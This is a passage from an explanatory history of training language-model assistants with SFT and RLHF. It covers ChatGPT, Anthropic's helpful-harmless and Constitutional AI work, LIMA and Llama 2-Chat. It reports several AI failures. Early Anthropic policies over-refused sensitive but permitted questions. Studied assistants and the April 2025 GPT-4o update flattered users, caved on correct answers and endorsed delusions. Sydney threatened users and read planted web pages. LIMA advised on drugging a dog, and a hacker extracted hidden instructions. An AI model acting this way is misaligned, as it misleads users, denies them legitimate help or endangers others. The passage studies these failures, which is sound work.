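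In 2025 the forum thread *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF* accused the company of misleading readers for ten months of 2022. One commenter replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, although its documentation was easy to misread and the company did little to correct the mistake. The accuser asked for one example of someone who had read it correctly at the time. The footnote makes it hard to prove that OpenAI lied outright, but "slightly different" poorly describes a method that leaves out the reinforcement learning.

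### Comparing text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

The release of text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022 offered a chance to see what PPO added. Scale AI tested the new model and its predecessor. It was not a neutral judge, since it had supplied human feedback for the new model and was promoting its own evaluation software, but its results were mixed.

| Test | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
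|---|---|---|
| Classifying 250 Yelp reviews, four examples in the prompt | 91.6% | 87.2% |
| Average length of a summary meant to be one sentence | 23 words | 42 words |
| Shortest such summary | 12 words | 32 words |

Without examples in the prompt, the newer model classified the reviews with more than 30% higher accuracy than text-davinci-002, and about as accurately as the older model did with examples. With examples, it did slightly worse, by 11 reviews out of 250. It was much better at writing poems that rhymed when asked. Its summaries were about 65% longer. Scale AI found the extra content useful on the whole but recommended the older model to anyone who needed brevity.

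We would expect this pattern if PPO made the model better at plain instructions and also pushed it towards the long answers that labelers tend to like. But the two models may differ in more than PPO. OpenAI noted in the index that it generally used the best datasets available at the time, so models trained by the same method might have different data. It called text-davinci-003 an improvement on text-davinci-002 without listing everything that had changed. The newer model had probably learned from newer comparisons and may have had better demonstrations or more pretraining. Isolating PPO would require training two models from the same base on the same ratings, which only OpenAI could have done with these models.

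The same problem affects the comparisons of variety. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), also from Conjecture, repeated some of Janus' tests with text-davinci-003, but the preference for 97 did not appear. Across four random-number prompts, neither fine-tuned model had consistently lower entropy than code-davinci-002, their base model. The post also weakened another of Janus' examples, a story about a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA, in which the narrator kept walking out early. In ten continuations by the original davinci, which had no fine-tuning, somebody left in six, and three became repetitive.

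The post's explanation is that RLHF includes a KL penalty and ordinary SFT does not. A small KL divergence limits how far the entropy can fall, but with a low β the penalty can still leave nearly all the probability on one answer, as it did for the toy prompt. The post concedes that its bound may be too loose to matter. It also concedes that OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published soon afterwards, shows an RLHF model with lower entropy and worse calibration, meaning its probabilities matched its actual accuracy less well.

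A reader who had generated a lot of poetry with both models strongly disagreed, having found text-davinci-003 narrower. It kept writing cheerful rhyming verse when told not to rhyme, whereas text-davinci-002 could switch subjects and forms. The reader suspected that next-token entropy misses this kind of narrowness, since a model whose stories all end in a wedding can still vary its wording along the way. The author had tried comparing whole texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers meant to capture a text's meaning, but gave up because the embeddings of similar texts were far apart.

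So the entropy test measures something different from what the reader experiences, and neither comes from a controlled experiment. How much the loss of variety matters depends on the use. Someone asking a factual question wants the best answer every time, and Christiano called the loss of entropy intentional. For fiction, the loss is a drawback. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) points out that early language models' incoherent personalities were a problem in conversation but useful for sampling literature from many perspectives.

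### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

In its announcement of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had trained the model with RLHF, using the same methods as InstructGPT but collecting the data slightly differently. The starting model came from the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training in early 2022.

For the SFT step, human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogues. For the reward model, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and sampled several alternatives, which the trainers ranked. It then fine-tuned the model with PPO. OpenAI repeated this process several times, so later rankings could cover answers from an already improved model.

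The announcement compares the two models' answers to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited he was to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506 before imagining the visit.

OpenAI also traced several of ChatGPT's faults to its training. The model was often too wordy, which the company blamed on overoptimization and on trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough. It sometimes gave false answers that sounded plausible. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

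SFT had a different problem with truth, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the trainer writes from their own knowledge. Suppose a trainer correctly names the architect of an obscure building. If the model has never learned the name, the example teaches it to answer confidently even when it has no basis for the answer. If the trainer doesn't know the architect and writes "I'm not sure", a model that does know learns to withhold the answer.

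### Did RLHF research mainly help safety?

UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after launch. Its success revived an old argument among safety researchers. RLHF had come largely from people who worked on it to make AI safer, and critics now asked whether they had mostly helped companies sell AI.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions and to train it towards the ones they rate highly. He expected this to run into trouble, since consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it is too late to correct it. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought that learning from expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest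 in those deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people would study how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, need the same methods.

Christiano responded to the charge that RLHF had sped up AI by arguing that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time. He said that imitation learning worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. He also thought it unwise to delay AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want, because people would underestimate what the models could do, and progress might be more abrupt once they found out.

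Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the essay appeared, replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano answered that the base model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, and that the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 was real but modest. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, released when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that SFT on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

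Habryka thought this last claim was probably the crux. He thought that good dialogues would have been much harder to produce and would have given developers less control, for example over controversial statements, which had caused earlier chatbots to fail. The API models partly support Christiano, since OpenAI had sold FeedME models as its default for most of 2022. But FeedME also used the human feedback that OpenAI had collected for its RLHF project, so the absence of PPO is only a partial defence if the charge is that research on human feedback helped to make products.

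A few weeks later Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had insulted and threatened users. Some people guessed that Microsoft had trained it with SFT and no RLHF. If so, he argued, the choice between the two methods determined whether the product was viable. Another commenter objected that Sydney repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 did not, which suggested poor training rather than a limit of SFT. Sydney also searched the web, and users planted pages for it to find. One participant guessed that RLHF does only a little more than SFT to produce good answers but much more to prevent bad ones. That would fit both the modest benchmark gains and a company's reluctance to release a model without RLHF.

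When Habryka and Christiano put numbers on their disagreement, they were closer than they had sounded. Habryka compared $10 billion of new investment with total AI investment of $200 to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano guessed that the ChatGPT release had brought artificial general intelligence forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly towards such systems and was worried about the race. In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI had shortened the time by a few days. Both acknowledged that their guesses were rough.

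Another critic argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This answers the objection, but it makes the case for RLHF depend on what safety researchers did with the extra time.

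Others worried that RLHF hides problems by training models to avoid behaviour that looks bad. Christiano agreed that some behaviour looks fine but is not. He argued that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic cases of a model misleading its overseers, which they need to study. He told critics who thought RLHF was less safe than imitation that almost all the changes they complained about came from SFT. He conceded that most of the benefits he claimed would disappear if training on human evaluations could never work, but he did not think anyone had shown that it couldn't.

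He found an argument about timing the most compelling one against his impact. The follow-up methods mostly did not work well with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models, so safety researchers could have left RLHF to others in the meantime and worked on approaches that work with smaller models. He had expected interesting results from debate with models the size of curie, one of GPT-3's smaller versions, but he underestimated the size needed by about two orders of magnitude.

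## Anthropic's assistants, 2021 to 2022

InstructGPT's training began with people writing example answers. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, also used supervised training before RLHF, but its model learned from its own behaviour under a good prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the first experiments. The researchers wanted a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and they tried the simplest methods first, on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

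### From a prompt to a trained model

Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They put this text in front of whatever the user typed, so that a base model would continue in the same manner. To measure the effect, the researchers wrote about 200 pairs of responses and checked how often a model favoured the better one. The prompt raised the scores, especially in larger models. The conversations contained no example of the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the larger models also did better on the questions about harm. The prompt made small models write worse code and the two largest write slightly better code.

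Contractors also chatted with prompted models of different sizes. Their ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed at 52 billion. Askell and colleagues suspected that the two largest models differed in quality, but that the contractors, who had brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly, couldn't tell them apart. The same limit would affect any method that learns from such judgements.

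A long prompt takes up part of the limited text a model can process at once, and it requires extra computation on every request. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would avoid both problems, but it doesn't have the same effect as putting them in the prompt. For example, a model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common and doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64.

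The researchers' solution was context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were present. The loss is

L = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. In Anthropic's next project, half of X came from pretraining data and half from questions and answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The original model read the prompt followed by each text, and the researchers stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely tokens at every position. The new model then learned to match them without seeing the prompt.

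Suppose the prompt changes the toy probabilities of A, B, C and D from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The distillation loss starts at 0.46 nats and reaches zero when the model gives the second set of probabilities without the prompt. SFT on D would instead keep raising D's probability towards 1. Context distillation needs no demonstrations beyond the prompt, but it can't improve on what the prompt already achieves. Contractors slightly preferred the prompted model, choosing it over the distilled one about 53% of the time.

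### Learning from good examples or from comparisons

Askell and colleagues next compared imitation with preference modelling, their name for training a reward model. Each dataset paired better answers with worse ones. They trained the imitation model on the better answers alone, with the usual SFT loss, and the preference model on both, with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then tested how well each model could pick the better answer in new pairs. The imitation model picked the answer with the higher average log-probability per token.

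Preference models did much better than imitation on three tasks where quality is a matter of degree, including the Reddit summaries of 2020, and their lead tended to grow with model size. The two methods were about equal on tasks with only two labels, such as whether a Python function passes its tests. With ranked data, imitation has to either train on only the very best answers, which leaves little data, or copy mediocre ones too, a choice that does not arise with correct code.

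The code result seems to conflict with the success of OpenAI's verifiers for maths problems. The researchers suggest that their imitation baseline was stronger because their code models had already seen a lot of Python. The experiments also tested how well models judge answers, not how well they write them. The researchers expected the two abilities to be linked, since reinforcement learning can only improve a policy as far as the preference model recognises good behaviour.

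Human comparisons are expensive, so Anthropic also tried training preference models on millions of public comparisons before human ones. These came from Stack Exchange, Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that reversed vandalism. The extra stage helped most when few human comparisons followed, and Anthropic kept it.

### A helpful and harmless assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) reported the full RLHF system. PPO started from a context-distilled model, with no SFT on human-written answers. Crowdworkers held conversations with Anthropic's models and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the better response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red teaming) and picked the *more harmful*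 response.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and vetted them by the quality of their writing. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, a lower rate than in OpenAI's projects. The researchers told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links.

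The largest preference model and the largest policy each had 52 billion parameters. The KL coefficient β was 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's, and the researchers thought they might not have needed the penalty at all. They noticed that for much of training the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, the scale that Gao and colleagues later used for overoptimization. Their explanation is that while the policy is near its starting point, moving it twice as far doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the KL divergence. In the toy example, raising the average reward from 1.0 to 1.1 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.005 nats, and raising it to 1.2 requires about 0.02.

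RLHF made small models worse at standard language tests, but it improved the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models on nearly all of them when the prompt contained no worked examples. Bai and colleagues call this an alignment bonus. Size can't fully explain it, because PPO had lowered the much larger InstructGPT's score on HellaSwag, one of the tests Anthropic also used.

### New comparisons every week

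A preference model is least reliable on very good answers, because its training data contains few of them and they are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final preference model predicted 74% of choices between responses from the context-distilled model, 70% between best-of-n responses and 67% between those of the RLHF models. Training moves a policy towards the very good answers, where the scores are least reliable. The researchers showed this by training one preference model on each half of their data and optimising a policy against the first. The two models gave the policy similar scores for roughly 150,000 samples, after which the first scored it higher than the second.

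They therefore repeated a cycle, roughly once a week for five weeks:

1. Train the best policy they could and put it in front of the crowdworkers.
2. Add the new comparisons to the old ones.
3. Train a new preference model on everything, then a new policy against it.

To offset the loss of variety that reinforcement learning causes, the researchers deployed several versions at once.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting model to one trained without the weekly data, but it was also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. The researchers ran a fairer test with two policies, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One used only comparisons from the context-distilled model, and the other used equal parts from the context-distilled model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly RLHF models. Crowdworkers preferred the second. This is good evidence for collecting comparisons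 from improved models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly RLHF models because the mixture also included best-of-n comparisons.

### PPO and best-of-64

Bai and colleagues also compared best-of-n with PPO. Crowdworkers rated the context-distilled model more highly as n rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. The paper says, "very roughly and heuristically", that the weekly-updated PPO models did about as well as best-of-64, or better. The best-of-n tests came from an earlier stage, with different data and settings.

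This is the reverse of WebGPT's result. The comparison is too loose to say why, but it may have contributed that Anthropic's preference models were trained on many PPO answers and that a chat reply needs no web search. PPO was more convenient because best-of-n made crowdworkers wait while the system wrote and scored every candidate. Anthropic raised their pay to make up for the delay.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

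The helpfulness and harmlessness data conflicted. A preference model trained on only one kind did far worse than chance at predicting choices in the other. Training on both worked, and larger models handled the mix better. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest preference model but by only 1.5% in the largest.

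The policies were harder to balance. Many earlier versions answered any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness while helpfulness still had room to improve. Replying "I can't answer that" earns a high harmlessness score and is easy to learn, whereas being helpful takes many different skills.

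The data collection made this worse because crowdworkers always continued with the more harmful response, so the conversations rarely showed a good reply to a harmful request after the first turn. The researchers wanted the model to explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, as a hostage negotiator might. The model could learn what to avoid from the data, but there were few examples of such replies. As a partial remedy, the researchers used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in PPO, and they recommended that others ask crowdworkers to choose the best response.

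### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's next method returned to SFT to deal with evasive answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements of harm with around ten written principles, called a constitution. They also wanted the aims of training to be readable, since tens of thousands of human choices are hard to summarise.

The first stage uses red-teaming prompts and a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the same model to identify what is harmful in its response, and it replies that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they tell it to rewrite the response, it advises against the hacking. They repeat the critique and revision with principles drawn at random, then fine-tune a pretrained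 model on the final revisions.

Unlike rejection sampling fine-tuning, this method can train the model on answers that weren't among its original samples. On the toy prompt, a critique of A might lead the model to write D. But the basic procedure doesn't score the final revision against the earlier drafts, so a poor rewrite can become a training example. In the researchers' tests, repeated revision progressively reduced harmfulness, and having the model write a critique first worked better than asking it for a rewrite directly.

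In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a language model picks the one that better follows a principle. The researchers train a preference model on these AI comparisons and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning. They call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

SFT makes the reinforcement learning easier. PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy produces, so it can rarely reinforce a reasoned refusal if the model almost never gives one. If such a response has a probability of one in 10,000, 1,000 draws will probably contain none. SFT on the revisions makes these refusals common, and reinforcement learning can then make them better and more reliable. The researchers credit SFT with a significant improvement and reinforcement learning with a further one.

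Crowdworkers judged the final models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harmlessness labels. However, the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The older models had learned from crowdworkers who rewarded evasion, so part of the gain reflects a change in what Anthropic asked for. The method also still relied on people, since human feedback had trained the helpful starting model and the researchers chose the principles in a way they call "fairly ad hoc". They also warned that automating supervision could make decisions harder to see.

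### Sycophancy

Constitutional AI replaced human preference judgments only for harmlessness. Anthropic still used them to train for helpfulness, and people sometimes prefer to be told they are right. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in four ways:

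- They asked for comments on arguments, poems and maths solutions. The assistants gave more positive feedback when the user claimed to like or to have written the text, and more negative feedback when the user disliked it.
- They replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, and the assistants sometimes replaced correct answers with false ones.
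- They added a hesitant suggestion to a factual question. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least.
- They credited famous poems to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the real poet when asked.

To look for a cause, the researchers turned to the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its 2022 assistant. GPT-4 described 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

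P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on which response has more of the feature, and each α is that feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference in reward split into named parts. It predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also raised a response's chances of being chosen.

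No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can magnify a small preference. Moving from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24. Suppose an agreeable and a candid answer are equally likely at first, and the agreeable one's reward is higher by this amount. At the optimum of the KL-penalised reward with β = 0.1, the agreeable answer is e^(0.24/0.1) ≈ 11 times as likely as the candid one.

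Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the preference model used to train Claude 2, with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and found that some forms of sycophancy increased while others decreased. They then built a second scorer by giving the same preference model a conversation in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Best-of-n with this scorer returned more truthful responses than best-of-n with the ordinary one. The same model wrote the answers in both cases, so the difference must come from the scoring. The ordinary preference model sometimes scored a less truthful answer above a more truthful one. This doesn't show that selecting answers with the ordinary scorer made them less truthful than picking one at random.

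SFT may contribute to sycophancy, as well as training on human preferences. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version after fine-tuning began. When the objection named an alternative answer, most fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers as often as weakly held ones.

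How much of this behavior counts as sycophancy is debatable. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that researchers define sycophancy in several ways and don't check whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues accept that the question of how far a model should defer to a user is nuanced. A user's doubt can be a good reason for a model to reconsider, but the model shouldn't apologize for a correct answer nearly every time a user questions it.

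### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Between 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the updated model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

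OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May the company published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trained its updates with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

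Suppose, for example, that honest criticism of a bad business plan scores 2 on the primary signal and 0 on user approval, while flattery scores 1 and 2. If only the primary signal counts, the criticism scores higher, 2 to 1. If approval gets 40% of the weight and the primary signal gets 60%, flattery scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could also have caused the flattery.

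Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. The user trial was also poorly suited to detecting it. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in both.

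OpenAI released the update and later called the decision "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the behaviour contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block future releases over it, even when user trials looked good.

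## LIMA and Llama 2-Chat: two answers from Meta in 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic had both built assistants using human comparisons, but no experiment had cleanly separated what the comparisons added from what SFT achieved alone. In 2023 Meta researchers published two papers that reached different conclusions. LIMA, published in May, used only SFT on 1,000 examples and concluded that a strong base model needs little else. Llama 2, published in July, described collecting more than a million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat and gave them much of the credit for the result. Puxin Xu and Yuning Mao worked on both papers.

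| | LIMA | Llama 2-Chat, largest version |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
| SFT examples | 1,000 | 27,540 |
| Human comparisons | None | 1,418,091 |
| Training after SFT | None | Rejection sampling fine-tuning, then PPO |
| Prompts in the main human evaluation | 300 | About 4,000 |
| Prompts in the safety test | 30 | About 2,000 |

### A thousand examples

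In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

The LIMA researchers chose widely varied prompts with answers that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. Stack Exchange supplied 400 examples, the how-to site wikiHow 200, a Reddit forum for fiction 150 and an academic collection of tasks 50. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves, including 13 that refuse all or part of a harmful request. They took highly rated answers from Stack Exchange and removed any that were very short, very long or written in the first person.

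Crowdworkers then compared one answer from LIMA with one from another model on each of 300 prompts. The table gives the share of prompts on which they preferred LIMA's answer or called a tie.

| Compared with | LIMA preferred or tied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |

LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, which had the same base model and 52,000 training examples. In smaller tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers had ChatGPT grade the model's answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange training answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Training on up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not improve the grade.

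The training set contained no conversations, and in ten test chats LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. The researchers added 30 example dialogues and trained it again. It then failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so the improvement supports the hypothesis. The earlier failures also show that a small dataset can easily leave out something every user would notice.

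### What LIMA's evaluation could miss

The percentages in the table count ties in LIMA's favour. Crowdworkers strictly preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time.

They also don't compare SFT with RLHF. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with PPO, but from a different base model, so LIMA's lead could come from LLaMA, from the 1,000 examples or from both. Zhou and colleagues could have tested the effect of RLHF directly by training LIMA further with human comparisons and measuring the difference, but they didn't. LIMA and Alpaca share a base model, but both used SFT, so comparing them gives evidence about the quality of SFT data.

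The researchers graded only 50 answers by hand, so rare faults were hard to detect. They rated half of the answers excellent and six as failures. About 60% of samples that size would miss a fault that affects one answer in a hundred. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, and that unlucky sampling during generation or a hostile prompt can produce a weak answer.

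LIMA responded safely to 80% of the 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. When one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a drug and gave dosing guidelines.

Preference votes are also weak evidence of accuracy. If fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to write like a knowledgeable assistant, its wrong answers will read like its right ones, and people comparing two answers may not notice the errors.

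### Llama 2-Chat's demonstrations and comparisons

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, agreed with much of this about SFT. They started with public instruction data but found it too uniform and low in quality. They got better results when they set aside millions of these examples and used a few thousand good ones from their own contractors, a finding they likened to LIMA's. They stopped collecting SFT examples at 27,540. When they compared 180 human-written answers with the SFT model's, the model's were often just as good, so they moved more of the annotation effort to comparing model answers.

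For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model and marked the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Helpfulness and safety can conflict, so the researchers trained a separate reward model for each. They added a margin m to the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) − m)

The margin is larger when the annotator's preference is stronger. In the toy example, D's reward is one point above C's, and without a margin the loss for preferring D is 0.31. If the annotator rated D significantly better and the margin m were 1, the loss would be 0.69, so training would keep pushing the two scores apart.

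On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model matched the annotators' choice 81% of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they considered the difference negligible. Touvron and colleagues argue that the clear cases matter most for improving the policy.

### Rejection sampling, version by version

The researchers trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. They repeated this cycle:

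1. Sample K answers to each prompt from the latest 70-billion-parameter model.
2. Score them with the best reward model available at the time.
3. Treat the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the new reference answer, and run SFT on these winners.
4. Collect comparisons between answers from the new model, and retrain the reward models on them.

The Llama 2 team measured the potential gain as the gap between the best and the median reward among up to 100 samples. In the toy prompt, the median answer is B, with a reward of 1. The best of 4 draws beats that by 1.08 on average, and the best of 16 by 1.81. Sampling has to be random enough for good answers to turn up, and the best temperature changed during training. For one RLHF version it was 1.2 to 1.3.

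Up to RLHF-V4, the researchers used only rejection sampling fine-tuning. After that, they ran PPO on the resulting model. They say the two methods differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling tries K answers to each prompt from a fixed model, whereas PPO tries one answer from a model that is updated at every step. Repeating the rejection sampling cycle makes the two methods more alike.

PPO needed a single reward, so the researchers used the safety model's score if the prompt was marked as risky or if that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness model's score otherwise. PPO took 200 to 400 iterations, each lasting about 330 seconds on the largest model, for a total of roughly 18 to 37 hours.

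Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety at RLHF-V3, before any PPO, according to Meta's own reward models. Meta had also used these reward models to select Llama 2-Chat's training answers, so their scores were probably biased in its favour. With GPT-4 as the judge, its lead was smaller, but the final version won more than 60% of the time. Human raters found the largest model about level with ChatGPT on helpfulness. It won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and so lost 32.5%. The human evaluation included no coding or reasoning prompts.

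It's hard to tell which part of the training caused the improvement. Each new version had another round of training, but also newer reward models and more prompts, and the paper doesn't isolate PPO's contribution. It also doesn't test what the same annotation effort would have achieved if it had gone into demonstrations.

Training reduced the variety of the model's answers more for factual prompts than for creative ones. The researchers sampled 25 answers to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts at many temperatures. Later versions gave nearly the same answer to a factual prompt even at high temperatures, but kept much more of their variety when asked for a poem. A single measure of entropy would not show this difference.

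### Forgotten rhymes and smaller models

Up to RLHF-V3, the researchers chose each version's training answers only from the previous version's samples. The model improved overall, but the researchers found by reading its output that RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems.

Touvron and colleagues don't explain the cause, but the selection step may be responsible, because it can only pick from what the latest model writes. If that model rhymes a little less often and the reward model doesn't penalise this, the next model learns from fewer rhymes, and the loss accumulates. If each version kept 90% of the skill, only 73% would be left after three. The team then also included the best answers from all earlier versions. They say this greatly improved performance and fixed the problem, but give no figures.

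The reward models needed comparisons between recent answers, as Anthropic's had. But the policy also benefited from old answers, which preserved abilities that recent samples no longer showed.

Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples. The researchers trained the smaller versions on its best answers but did not study the effect of this distillation. A smaller experiment suggests that it helps. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied rejection sampling fine-tuning to the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. The model's average score, given by a reward model rather than human judges, rose from −1.23 to 0.21 when it learned from its own best answers, and to 0.74 when it learned from those of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

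Touvron and colleagues also filtered the answers they used for a kind of context distillation. They put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of hostile prompts, collected the model's answers and trained it to give the same answers without the instruction. The instruction sometimes made a good answer vague, so they kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.

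### The family of filtered fine-tuning

OpenAI's FeedME had used labelers as the filter. Related methods mostly use a reward model or an answer key:

- Expert iteration, which Ouyang and colleagues had suggested trying, alternates between searching for better answers and training the model to imitate them.
- *STaR* (2022) has a model reason through problems, keeps the reasoning that reaches the right answer, shows the model the answers it missed so that it can write reasoning towards them, and fine-tunes on both kinds.
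- RAFT draws K answers to each prompt in a batch, fine-tunes on the highest-scoring ones and repeats until the reward stops rising.
- ReST, as *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) describes it, generates a large dataset in a "Grow" step and reuses it in several "Improve" steps of training.
- RSO, from *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), samples 64 answers from the SFT model, keeps 8 by a random acceptance rule and uses them to form preference pairs.
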